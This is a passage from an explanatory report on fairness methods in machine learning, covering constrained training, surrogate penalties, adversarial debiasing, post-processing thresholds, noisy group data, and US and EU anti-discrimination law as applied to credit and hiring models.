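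If the learner is flexible and has access to the group attribute, it applies a separate threshold to each group, which is the same form of rule that post-processing produces. For someone in group A who repays with probability p, accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 0.2 and refusing has an expected loss of p, so the learner accepts when p is above 0.6. In group B, it accepts when p is above 0.4.

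Suppose repayment probabilities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group A, and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. With a threshold of 1/2 for everyone, the lender accepts 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B, and makes the wrong decision in 28.75% of cases. With thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, it accepts exactly half of each group and makes the wrong decision in 30% of cases. The multipliers in this round are therefore already the equilibrium ones. A lender who trained an accurate score without the constraint and then moved the thresholds to 0.6 and 0.4 would make the same decisions.

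The two multipliers add up to 0.2, so the first percentage point of slack in the constraint would lower the error rate by about 0.2 points.

If the learner is not given the group attribute, it has to average the adjustment over the groups, weighted by their probabilities given the features. For an applicant whose features imply a 75% chance of being in group A, the average adjustment is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the threshold is 0.55. Zhang, Li and colleagues derived the same correction for post-processing without the group attribute. Training under the constraint and post-processing can give different results when the learner is restricted, for instance to linear rules. Reweighting the data may then produce a different linear rule, which no choice of thresholds on the original rule would reproduce.

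### The randomized classifier and its guarantees

The classifiers from successive rounds often swing back and forth. In the example, multipliers above 0.5 would lead the learner to refuse everyone in group A and accept everyone in group B, and the opponent would then push the other way. Agarwal and colleagues therefore return the average of all the rounds, which means the lender draws one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant. If one classifier's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher for group A than for group B, and another's is 10 points lower, using the first a third of the time and the second the rest of the time closes the gap.

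The objections to lotteries in post-processing apply here too, although the draw affects only applicants on whom the classifiers disagree. The lender also has to store every classifier in the mixture, which Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, consider impractical for large neural networks.

On the training data, the error rate is at most 2ν above that of the best randomized classifier that meets the constraints. The violation exceeds the slack by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 20 and ν = 0.01, that is 5.1 percentage points, which many lenders would consider too much. Raising B to 100 reduces this to about one point, but the worst-case number of rounds grows with the square of B. For demographic parity with two groups, the bound is already about 100 million rounds at B = 20. Implementations therefore cap the number of rounds, and a developer who stops at the cap has to measure the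 violation because the theorem no longer limits it.

The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the best possible classifier in every round. Logistic regression, for example, only approximates this because it minimizes a smooth loss. New data also introduces sampling error, which for most types of classifier shrinks with the square root of the number of records in each group.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a grid search that produces a single classifier instead of a random choice among several. With two groups and demographic parity, the adjustment in one group determines the adjustment in the other, so one can try a range of values for a single number, train a classifier for each, and pick the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. Equalized odds requires a grid over two numbers. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized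 odds, which is too many to search.

### How the method did in its first tests

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on census data about income (the Adult dataset), the COMPAS data, bar exam results, and Dutch census data about occupations. They trained logistic regression and boosted trees, varied the slack from 0.1 to 10 points, and measured errors and violations on a held-out quarter of the records. They compared the method with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method and two forms of pre-processing.

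On almost every dataset, most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch data, where errors rose the most in relative terms. The reductions method matched or beat the others, up to statistical uncertainty. Reweighting the data once before training gave good accuracy but often left a substantial disparity. Relabelling cases near the decision boundary was frequently less accurate and left a larger disparity than some other method. Post-processing reduced the disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than the reductions method did at a similar disparity.

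In these tests, all the methods could use the group attribute when making decisions, so the tests do not show how well the reductions method performs without it, even though being able to work without it is one of the method's benefits. It takes a separate comparison to tell whether the method still outperforms post-processing when both start from equally good models.

### Scores and more than two classes

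Many institutions want a predictor to give a loan officer a score rather than make the decision. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) extends the method from yes-or-no decisions to scores. Demographic parity for a score means that the same share of each group scores above any given value, so parity holds whatever common threshold the lender later sets. Because this amounts to infinitely many constraints, the algorithm rounds scores to a grid and treats each grid value as a separate yes-or-no problem.

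The same paper proposes another criterion, bounded group loss, which minimizes the overall loss while keeping each group's average loss below a fixed limit. Unlike an equality constraint, it gives no reason to make predictions worse for one group just to match the group that is hardest to predict. If no predictor meets the limit for some group, the developer learns that this group needs more data or better features.

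Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, adapt the method to decisions with many classes. Their version of demographic parity requires the predictor to assign each class to the same share of every group, so there is no need to specify a favorable class. With two groups, this takes four inequalities per class. In each round, every training case has one number per class, which starts at +1 for the true class and −1 for the others and changes with the multipliers. The class with the highest positive number becomes the case's label for that round, and the largest absolute value becomes its weight. The algorithm can also enforce demographic parity and equalized odds together.

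Boubekraoui and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on seven datasets with three or more classes. All versions of the method narrowed the gaps on every dataset. In 19 of 21 combinations of dataset and fairness measure, at least one version beat the unconstrained predictor on both fairness and F1 score, a measure of predictive quality. Predictions became noticeably worse only on the crime and obesity datasets, which had the most classes. Results on these two were also the most sensitive to the settings, and a very small slack hurt predictions there. The method found more good compromises than a rival pre-processing method when used with boosted trees, but fewer with random forests.

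Their tests with two classes show why someone might want several constraints at once. On the Adult data, enforcing demographic parity alone made the gaps in error rates wider than with no constraint. Enforcing both criteria narrowed every gap, though enforcing only one usually did better on that criterion. Not all of these datasets are about people, and in one the two "groups" are types of wine, so the results are mainly evidence that the algorithm works technically.

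### Penalties and limits on a smooth stand-in

The second route is cheaper, because it trains one predictor once. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replace the gap in acceptance rates with a covariance. Let z(i) be 1 if person i is in group A and 0 otherwise, let z̄ be the average of z, and let d(i) be the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive for acceptance. Training minimizes the usual loss subject to

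−c ≤ (1/N) · Σ (z(i) − z̄) · d(i) ≤ c

A developer can also add the covariance to the loss as a penalty. For a linear predictor, the covariance is a linear function of the weights, so the problem is convex and standard software finds the best solution. The trained predictor does not need the group attribute as an input. No other predictor of the same type has both a lower loss and a lower covariance.

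However, the lender cares about acceptance rates, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between the two only empirically. No formula converts c into a gap in acceptance rates, so the developer has to train with several values of c and measure the gap each time.

A predictor can satisfy the covariance limit and still accept the groups at different rates. Suppose each group has 100 applicants. In group A, 50 are at distance +1 and 50 at −1. In group B, 10 are at +9 and 90 at −1. The average distance is zero in both groups, so the covariance is zero and the predictor satisfies the strictest possible limit. The lender still accepts 50% of group A and 10% of group B. Acceptance rates can also be equal when the covariance is not zero, as they would be if 50 applicants in group B were at +5 and 50 at −1.

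In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) found that many stand-ins in use have this weakness, and that a model can satisfy one and still be surprisingly unfair. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to people far from the boundary, like the ten in group B. Under a linear stand-in, about 8% of people in the Adult data and 5% in COMPAS were such outliers, and the predictor accepted almost all of them. A few outliers can dominate the average distance, so results also vary more between runs.

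One remedy is to limit how much any one person can affect the measure. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes a common stand-in that sets all positive distances to zero, which removes outliers among the accepted but not among the refused. Yao and colleagues instead use the sigmoid 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d)), an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1 and gets steeper as w increases. In the example above, where the real gap is 40 points, the sigmoid gives 16 points with w = 1 and 39 points with w = 5.

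A steep curve is harder to train with because it is nearly flat except very close to the boundary. For someone at a distance of 1, the slope with w = 5 is about a sixth of the slope with w = 1, so the gradient does less to move that person across. In experiments on three datasets, the adjustable sigmoid gave smaller gaps and more stable results than the unbounded stand-ins, with similar accuracy. Choosing w automatically is still an open problem.

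A bounded stand-in for the step function can still miss the intended limit. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), predictors trained with an unscaled sigmoid missed it by a wide margin, while those trained with a closer approximation of the step almost met it. Rescaling the stand-ins brought the intended and actual limits much closer together. Developers can easily detect all these failures by counting acceptances in each group, but they will not notice them if they look only at the training objective.

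A stand-in that works as intended can still lead to levelling down. In data from a bank's marketing campaign, Zafar and colleagues treated clients aged 25 to 60 as the protected group. Their constrained predictors equalized the acceptance rates only by moving younger and older clients out of the positive class, because this reduced accuracy the least. Zafar and colleagues then minimized the covariance instead of the loss, and limited how much the loss could rise for each person so that everyone in the favored group whom the original predictor accepted would still be accepted. The resulting predictors accepted more people in both groups, but were less accurate than the first constrained predictors at the same ratio of acceptance rates.

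### An adversary that guesses the group

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell train a second neural network, the adversary, to guess a person's group from the predictor's output. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the output. For equalized odds, it also receives the true outcome, so the output helps it only if the output contains information about the group that the outcome does not.

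Let g be the gradient of the predictor's own loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. In each step the predictor's weights move in the direction opposite to

g − proj(g) − α·h

where proj(g) is the part of g that lies along h. Subtracting it prevents an improvement in accuracy from helping the adversary as a side effect. The last term makes the adversary's guesses worse, and α sets how strongly. The developer also has to choose the size of the adversary and the learning rates of both networks.

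If training converges and even the best possible adversary can do no better than guess from the groups' sizes, the constraint holds. But training may not converge, and the adversary may be so weak that its failure is only weak evidence that the constraint holds. For example, an adversary that fits a logistic regression to the score alone does no better than guessing from the groups' sizes exactly when the average score is the same in both groups, which is the covariance condition again. This adversary would not detect the disparity in the example above, where the lender accepts 50% of one group and 10% of the other.

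Training may also never settle. In the simplest game of this kind, one player picks x to make the product x·y small and another picks y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each player repeatedly takes a gradient step of size 0.1, they circle the equilibrium and drift outward, and after 100 steps they are about 64% farther from it than when they started. The reductions method can still work when the players circle because it averages over rounds, but neural network developers usually keep only the final version, which may come from any point on the circle.

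Both problems can show up in the adversary's log loss. A loss that keeps rising and falling indicates circling. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.693. A loss that stays at this value from the start may only indicate a weak adversary, so the developer should freeze the predictor, train a new and stronger adversary on its outputs, and check whether the new one does better.

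### Constrained boosting

Boosted trees are among the most widely used predictors for tabular data such as loan records. Boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors of the earlier trees. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) trains boosted trees while limiting the gaps between groups in false positive rates, true positive rates or both.

FairGBM solves the same kind of game as the reductions method, but each round adds one tree instead of training a new classifier. Because the gradient of a real error rate is zero almost everywhere, each new tree fits the gradient of the loss plus a smooth proxy for the constraint. FairGBM updates the multipliers using the real error rates. Unlike a fixed penalty, a multiplier therefore keeps rising when the proxy constraint is met but the real gap is still too wide, and later trees put more weight on closing the gap.

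The developer has to choose the slack and how fast the multipliers grow, as well as the usual boosting settings, such as the number and depth of trees. If the multipliers grow too slowly, training can end before the constraint has much effect, and if they grow too fast, later trees overcorrect and may reverse the gap. Theoretical guarantees for games that combine a stand-in with the real constraint generally cover a random mixture of the models from different rounds, so a developer who deploys only the final model has to check the gap directly.

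### Representations that hide the group

A developer can also apply the constraint to the features, before the predictor makes any decision. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes each person by their degree of membership in a fixed number of prototypes. Training determines where the prototypes lie among the data. The objective is a weighted sum of three terms: how well the memberships predict the outcome, how well they reproduce the original features, and how much the groups' average memberships differ.

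This approach is appealing because one representation can serve many later uses. If the representation were independent of the group, every predictor built on it would satisfy demographic parity. Equal average memberships are a weaker condition. They ensure equal acceptance rates if the decision maker assigns each person to one prototype at random, with the memberships as probabilities. They also ensure equal average scores if the score is a weighted sum of the memberships, but a threshold on that score can still accept the groups at different rates, for the same reason as with the covariance.

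The developer has to set the weights of the three terms and the number of prototypes. Zafar and colleagues object that the number of prototypes is rather arbitrary, even though accuracy depends on it. They also object that the problem is not convex, so training may stop at a solution that is not the best one. Other methods learn the representation with a neural network and an adversary, so they share the problems of adversarial training. Both kinds of representation are tested by training a new classifier to predict the group from the learned representation. The strongest classifier tried so far gives only a lower limit on how much the representation reveals about the group.

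### Constraints that hold only on the training data

A predictor can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data and violate it on new people. Deng and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. They trained a neural network to recognize blond hair and used the grid search version of the reductions method to enforce equalized odds between men and women.

| Slack | Violation on training data | Violation on test data |
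|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| 5 points | 9.5% | 17.9% |
| 10 points | 11.4% | 26.2% |

The network's fairness violation exceeded the allowed slack even on the training data, which can happen because grid search comes with no guarantee about the single model it returns. The violation was roughly two or three times as large on new photos.

A fairness constraint can hold on the training data and fail on new data, largely because a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. If it classifies every training case correctly, the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. Equalized odds then holds on the training data, and the constraint has nothing left to correct. On new data the network makes mistakes, more of them in groups for which it had few examples. Simple models are less vulnerable. When Deng and colleagues trained logistic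 regression on the Adult data with a slack of 1 point, the violation was 6.8% in training and 6.7% on the test data. Narla found the same weakness in post-processing when the thresholds were chosen using records that a random forest had already been fitted to.

Deng and colleagues' own method changes the loss so that the network has to classify examples from small groups with a larger margin. On CelebA, this lowered the test violation from 20.3% to 2.8% at the smallest slack. The 2.8% is probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose each method's settings using its results on the test data, and their method has more settings to choose.

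A developer could also hold some records out of training and use them to measure the violations that set the multipliers. The constraint would then respond to mistakes on people the network has not seen. However, as in post-processing, small groups have few records to hold out.

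## Which approach is open: access to the model, group data and the law

The methods described so far may require an organization to retrain the predictor, know which group each person belongs to, and have a legal right to use that information. A bank that builds its own credit model may be able to retrain it but not know applicants' groups or have a legal right to use them. A college that buys software from a vendor may have group data but no access to the model.

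### What a buyer can change

A company that builds its own predictor can intervene at any stage, but training it under a constraint takes more work than adjusting its outputs. Hsu and colleagues, who worked at LinkedIn, point out that a penalty suited to one type of model may not suit another, and that engineers have to adjust each model's training separately. A central fairness team can attach the same post-processing tool to many models and compare each adjusted model with its original version on live users. Thresholds are also easier to explain to lawyers and product managers than penalty strengths.

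Buyers of a predictor can often adjust only its outputs. Many colleges buy early-warning systems, which predict which students will fail to finish their programs, under contracts that generally prohibit changing the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what a college can achieve within that limit. They could not experiment on a vendor's model, so they trained a replica on half of 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario, then treated it as a model they could not change. They measured all results on 42,138 students whose records they had not used in training.

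The replica predicts which students will succeed, and advisors contact the rest. So a false positive is a struggling student whom no advisor contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an advisor's time. The table shows how six post-processing methods affected the gap between domestic and international students.

| Method | Predictions changed | Predicted to succeed: domestic, international | Struggling students missed: domestic, international |
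|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 75.6%, 91.6% | 43.8%, 56.3% |
| One tuned threshold for everyone | 942 | 79.4%, 91.6% | 49.9%, 56.4% |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 0 | 75.6%, 91.6% | 43.8%, 56.3% |
| Relabelling borderline cases | 1,141 | 71.3%, 92.1% | 38.4%, 58.2% |
| Flipping predictions with high "bias scores" | 76 | 75.6%, 91.2% | 43.8%, 55.1% |
| Correcting one group with a surrogate model | 706 | 75.6%, 95.6% | 43.8%, 77.3% |
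| Group thresholds aimed at a 50% success rate | 15,485 | 47.0%, 43.6% | 16.4%, 8.7% |

Relabelling and the surrogate model both widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students. Each method favors the group treated as disadvantaged, which in McConvey and colleagues' versions was the smaller group. International students therefore received the favorable corrections, even though the replica already predicted success for more of them. The corrections were also of doubtful benefit, since the surrogate method left 77% of struggling international students without a call from an advisor. When the researchers favored the group with the lower predicted success rate, the surrogate method changed nothing, while relabelling narrowed the gap from 16.1 to 8.6 points but missed more struggling domestic students.

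The last method in the table comes closest to demographic parity, but it flags more than half of all students. McConvey and colleagues estimate that a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students would have about 100 flagged students per advisor, which makes the system useless for deciding whom to help first. However, they chose the 50% target, and demographic parity only requires the two groups' rates to be equal. A target of 82%, the overall rate before any adjustment, would have flagged 18% of each group, which is within the 8% to 25% they consider feasible.

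A very small group seems to have caused the worst result for gender. Before any adjustment, the true positive rates of women and men differed by 3.5 points, but the rate for students of unknown gender was about 30 points lower. The test data included 42 such students, 18 of whom succeeded. To bring the gap in true positive rates below 5 points, the bias-score method changed 4,842 predictions. The share of struggling students missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

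McConvey and colleagues call adjustments "fairness theatre" when they improve the metrics on a college's dashboard but leave students with the same errors or worse ones. They trace the problem to procurement, which denies colleges access to the features, the training data and the definition of success. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the worst failures came from choices a buyer could have checked beforehand, such as which group to favor and what target to set. The six methods they tested did not include Hardt and colleagues' linear program, which needs only the outputs, group labels and past outcomes that the college already had.

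The study also covers only one college, and McConvey and colleagues could not check whether the replica's predictions match those of the system the college uses. The college had helped some students in the past but kept no record of which ones, so the recorded outcomes may mislead in the same way as in Mishler and colleagues' tutoring example. The definition of success is also crude, because a student who transfers to another institution counts as a failure, and adjusting the outputs cannot fix that.

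### Who knows the group attribute, and when

The choice of method also depends on whether the organization knows people's groups in its past records, in new cases, or in both.

| Where the organization has the group attribute | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Past records and new cases | Use any of the methods |
| Past records only | Train under a constraint, or adjust outputs using a group estimated from the features |
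| New cases only | Accept equal shares of each group, but not equalize error rates, because it has no outcomes by group |
| Neither | Collect data from volunteers, or estimate the group from other information |

Even a little group data can help. Hsu and colleagues suggest asking volunteers for it and using their records to choose among models trained without it. In their tests on ten datasets, methods that used no group data had difficulty making scores mean the same thing in every group, and methods that used it only during training did substantially better.

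Lenders often lack the attribute because they are not allowed to ask for it. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) gives the example of US credit card companies, which have no right to ask applicants about race but must show that their decisions do not discriminate. The paper proposes that people report their group with deliberate noise. For instance, each applicant's device could report the true group with probability 3/4 and the other group with probability 1/4. The lender then can't be certain of any individual's group, but it can still estimate group averages.

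Noise in the reported groups makes a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose the two groups have equal numbers of good borrowers, and the lender accepts 80% of them in group A and 50% in group B. If 75% of the good borrowers who report each group belong to it, the acceptance rate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5% among those who report A and 57.5% among those who report B. The measured gap is 15 points, but the true gap is 30. A lender that knows the reporting probabilities can correct for this by doubling the measured gap, but this also doubles the sampling error, so the lender needs about four times as many records for the same precision.

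Mozannar and colleagues prove that if a predictor ignores the reported group, its error rates are equal across the reported groups exactly when they are equal across the true ones. A lender can therefore impose the constraint with noisy group labels and still train for equal error rates across the true groups. In this example, though, allowing a 5-point gap between reported groups would allow a 10-point gap between true ones.

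Post-processing has no such guarantee because it uses the noisy label to make the decision. Suppose the lender tries to achieve equal opportunity by also accepting 35% of the predicted negatives who report group B. Both reported groups then have a true positive rate of 72.5%, so the lender's records show no gap. The actual rates are about 82% in group A and 63% in group B, because the quarter of group B who reported A were not eligible for the extra acceptances, while the quarter of group A who reported B were. To equalize the actual rates this way, the lender would have to accept 92% of the predicted negatives who report B, compared with 60% if the labels were accurate.

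Mozannar and colleagues combine the two stages. They train a predictor on half of the data with the reductions method, using the reported groups and leaving the group out of the inputs. They then adjust its outputs on the other half with a version of Hardt and colleagues' linear program that corrects for the noise. The guarantee for the first step weakens as the type of model gets more complex, and the second step removes that dependence. On the Adult data, with sex as the group attribute, the combined method left a smaller disparity than the first step alone at every level of privacy, but was less accurate.

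Some people may report their group accurately and others not at all. The reductions method still works with a small change. The learner trains on everyone, while the opponent sets the multipliers using only the people who reported. The accuracy guarantee then depends on the total number of records, and the fairness guarantee on the number of people who reported. For equalized odds, this works if whether people report depends only on their group and outcome. It can fail if, say, good borrowers in group B with thin credit files are less likely to report, because the lender would then overestimate how well it treats good borrowers in that group.

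If nobody reports their race, the lender can estimate it from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, but such estimates can bias the measured disparity. For equalized odds, even the exact probability of each group given the features is not enough, because among people with the same features, that probability can differ between those who repay and those who default. Mozannar and colleagues show that a proxy that also takes the outcome into account gives a consistent estimate, but learning that proxy requires data that include the group.

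### Treatment, impact and an early case of post-processing

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a group without a legitimate justification. The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case.

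An unconstrained predictor that accepts 50% of one racial group and 20% of another may have an unlawful disparate impact if its user cannot justify the disparity. Using a lower threshold for the second group would fix the disparity, but applying different standards by race is disparate treatment. Employers and the government faced this problem decades before research on fairness in machine learning began.

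In the 1980s, the US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average than others, so the Service converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group, a practice called within-group norming. If scores are normally distributed and two groups' averages are one standard deviation apart, a score equal to the higher average is at the 50th percentile of the higher-scoring group and the 84th percentile of the other. Employers who took the top 20% by percentile would take 20% of each group. Within-group norming was therefore post-processing for demographic parity, equivalent to setting a separate score threshold for each group.

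A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the practice in 1989 and recommended continuing to adjust scores. It reasoned that the test predicted job performance only modestly well, so a common cutoff would screen out capable minority workers more often than equally capable white workers. This reasoning resembles the argument for equal opportunity. Critics objected that two people with the same answers received different results because of their race.

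Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring predictor counts as an employment test, this appears to rule out the group-specific thresholds used in standard post-processing, including any lottery whose probabilities depend on the group. The section does not address how an employer may design a test.

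### Credit law after the 2026 rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating based on characteristics that include race, sex and age. It has no equivalent of Section 106, but its general prohibition covers a lender that sets thresholds by race. Age is a partial exception, because the Act allows lenders to use it in a statistically sound scoring system.

From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, also covered disparate impact. This changed after an executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21, which states that the Act does not recognize such liability. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau had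 already told Congress that it was looking only for intentional discrimination. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The legal dispute is largely about whether the wording of the credit statute covers disparate impact. In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that laws covering disparate impact refer to the effects of an action, as when the Fair Housing Act forbids making a dwelling "unavailable" because of race. The credit statute has no such phrase. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that cites *Griggs* and says courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also argue that intent is hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The Supreme Court has never decided the question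 for credit. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts asked a federal court to overturn parts of the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

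Disparate impact remains a risk for lenders and employers even if the rule survives. The Supreme Court has recognized it under employment law and the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, and private plaintiffs can sue even if federal agencies choose not to enforce it. Some states have their own rules. Lenders told the CFPB that for these reasons they would still have to measure how their policies affect different groups. Under federal law, a bank might therefore have to justify a disparity in its mortgage model but not a similar one in its credit card model.

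### Whether a constraint in training is safer than group thresholds

If a lender trains under a constraint and leaves the group attribute out of the inputs, two applicants with the same features get the same score whatever their race, and the lender does not need to know their race when it decides. Group thresholds can give those applicants different decisions, and the lender must know their race to apply them. These differences are the main reason to think that training under a constraint carries less legal risk.

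*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) offers some support for this view. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because almost no minority candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to disparate-impact liability. But the Court added that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a predictor resembles designing a test, and changing its outputs by group resembles altering the results.

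The opposing argument is that intent matters more than timing. A developer who imposes a constraint chooses the predictor because of how it affects racial groups. The reductions method explicitly treats groups differently during training. In the earlier example, it gave a good borrower's record a weight of 0.8 in group A and 1.2 in group B. Even if the resulting predictor doesn't take the group attribute as an input, it can reconstruct it from other features. LexBlog's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026) explains that under the Bureau's new commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful if a lender intentionally designs or applies them as proxies for a prohibited characteristic. A plaintiff could argue that a constrained predictor uses its features as proxies in this way.

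The Bureau objects to disparate-impact liability partly because it may lead lenders to consider prohibited characteristics when they develop their policies, which the Bureau regards as contrary to the Act's purpose. This gives developers another reason for concern, because training under a fairness constraint fits that description. Opponents of the rule replied that the Bureau had given no examples of lenders considering such characteristics, and that credit differs from college admissions because a loan to one applicant need not deprive another of one.

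In a lawsuit filed in September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar argument against New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule. It contends that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. If courts accept this argument broadly, training constraints would be at legal risk along with group thresholds.

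However, courts have not treated every policy with a racial aim as disparate treatment. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a race-neutral admissions plan at a selective public high school in Virginia, although the school board had adopted it partly to increase diversity, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But that plan never used individual applicants' race, whereas a training constraint uses the race of people in past records.

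On balance, a constraint in training is easier to defend legally than group thresholds, provided that the finished predictor does not receive the group attribute. A predictor that does receive it can learn a separate threshold for each group, which removes most of the legal advantage. Using group data only to compare finished models is probably even less risky, though Hsu and colleagues warn that the law is ambiguous even about collecting such data for audits.

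### Sensitive data under European law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about race, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Sex and age do not have this special protection, so a developer can more easily test for disparities between men and women than between ethnic groups.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems, a category that includes most credit scoring and hiring tools. The company that develops the system, called the provider, may process specially protected data if strictly necessary and if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, may not pass them to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever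 comes first.

As adopted, the exception did not cover organizations that only use a system, such as a college that bought one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to those organizations and to AI systems that are not high-risk. The change would make it easier for a buyer to measure disparities in a vendor's outputs and choose a correction.

Permission to process data on group membership does not make it lawful to treat the groups differently. EU directives prohibit direct discrimination by race or sex in access to goods and services, though they allow some measures that compensate for disadvantage. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference. A lender that set different thresholds for men and women would face a similar objection.

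The conditions in Article 10(5) also suit training better than post-processing. A developer can use the group attribute while it trains and tests the predictor, and then delete it, but a lender that applies a different threshold to each group needs the attribute of every new applicant for as long as it uses the system.

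## When adjusting outputs is enough and when it fails

For a lender that can do either, setting thresholds by group is simpler than retraining the predictor. If the score is Bayes-optimal, meaning it equals the true probability of repayment, thresholds reduce accuracy no more than the fairness constraint requires. With any other score, the extra loss depends on whether the score separates the applicants whom the best fair rule would treat differently.

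### Why the true probability is enough

Hardt and colleagues proved that the best predictor under equalized odds can be derived from the Bayes-optimal score and the group attribute alone. A lender who has these two cannot improve its decisions by also using the applicant's other features. The result holds for any loss function and for any fairness condition that depends only on how often each combination of group, outcome and decision occurs, including equal opportunity and demographic parity.

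The proof takes any predictor that meets the constraint and builds an equally good one that uses only the score and the group. Suppose 100 applicants in one group have a score of 0.7, and the original predictor accepts 40 of them according to their occupation. The replacement accepts each of the 100 with 40% probability. On average, both rules accept 40 people, 28 of whom repay. Using occupation doesn't improve the original predictor, because the score already takes it into account and each of the 100 has the same 70% chance of repaying. Repeating this for every score in every group gives a rule with the same true and false positive rates as the original, and so the same loss.

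The argument fails if the score is right only on average. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 50 have a 50% chance. A predictor that uses their features could select 40 people from the first group, of whom 36 would repay. A rule that uses only the score can't separate the two groups, so only 28 of the 40 people it selects would repay.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend the result to partly met constraints and to more fairness measures. They find that the best tradeoffs between fairness and the decision maker's utility always come from group-specific thresholds on the true probability, whether developers change the data, the training or the outputs. In one of their examples, a predictor trained under a constraint applied group-specific thresholds even though it had no access to the group attribute. Their measures each compare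 a single average across groups, such as the true positive rate, whereas equalized odds constrains two rates at once and so can still require a lottery.

For some fairness measures, the optimal rule accepts people who score below a threshold and refuses those who score above it. This can happen when the constraint requires equal positive predictive values, because a lender can lower the repayment rate among one group's accepted applicants by choosing people who are less likely to repay. The more reliable applicants the lender refuses would have good reason to complain.

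### How close the score has to be

Hardt and colleagues also limited the loss from using an imperfect score. Take everyone with a given group and outcome, such as the good borrowers in group A, and compare the share of them above some threshold on the learned score with the share above the same threshold on the Bayes-optimal score. The distance between the two scores is the largest such difference for any threshold, group and outcome. If losses lie between 0 and 1, post-processing the learned score costs at most

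2√2 × distance

more than the best possible predictor under the same constraint. The reason is that replacing one score with the other changes a group's true and false positive rates at each threshold by no more than the distance. The best point that both groups can reach therefore moves only a little, and so does the loss.

With a distance of 0.01, the error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points above the optimum, and with a distance of 0.05, at most 14 points. Beyond a distance of about 0.18, the bound is useless, because a lender can always keep its error rate to 50% or less by accepting everyone or refusing everyone.

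A small distance from the Bayes-optimal score is sufficient for adjusting outputs to work well, but it is not necessary. If a lender halved all its scores, the distance could become large, but the lender could halve its thresholds too and make the same decisions. The lender also cannot calculate the distance, because it does not know the Bayes-optimal score. The bound is therefore mainly a reason to make the score as accurate as possible before choosing thresholds.

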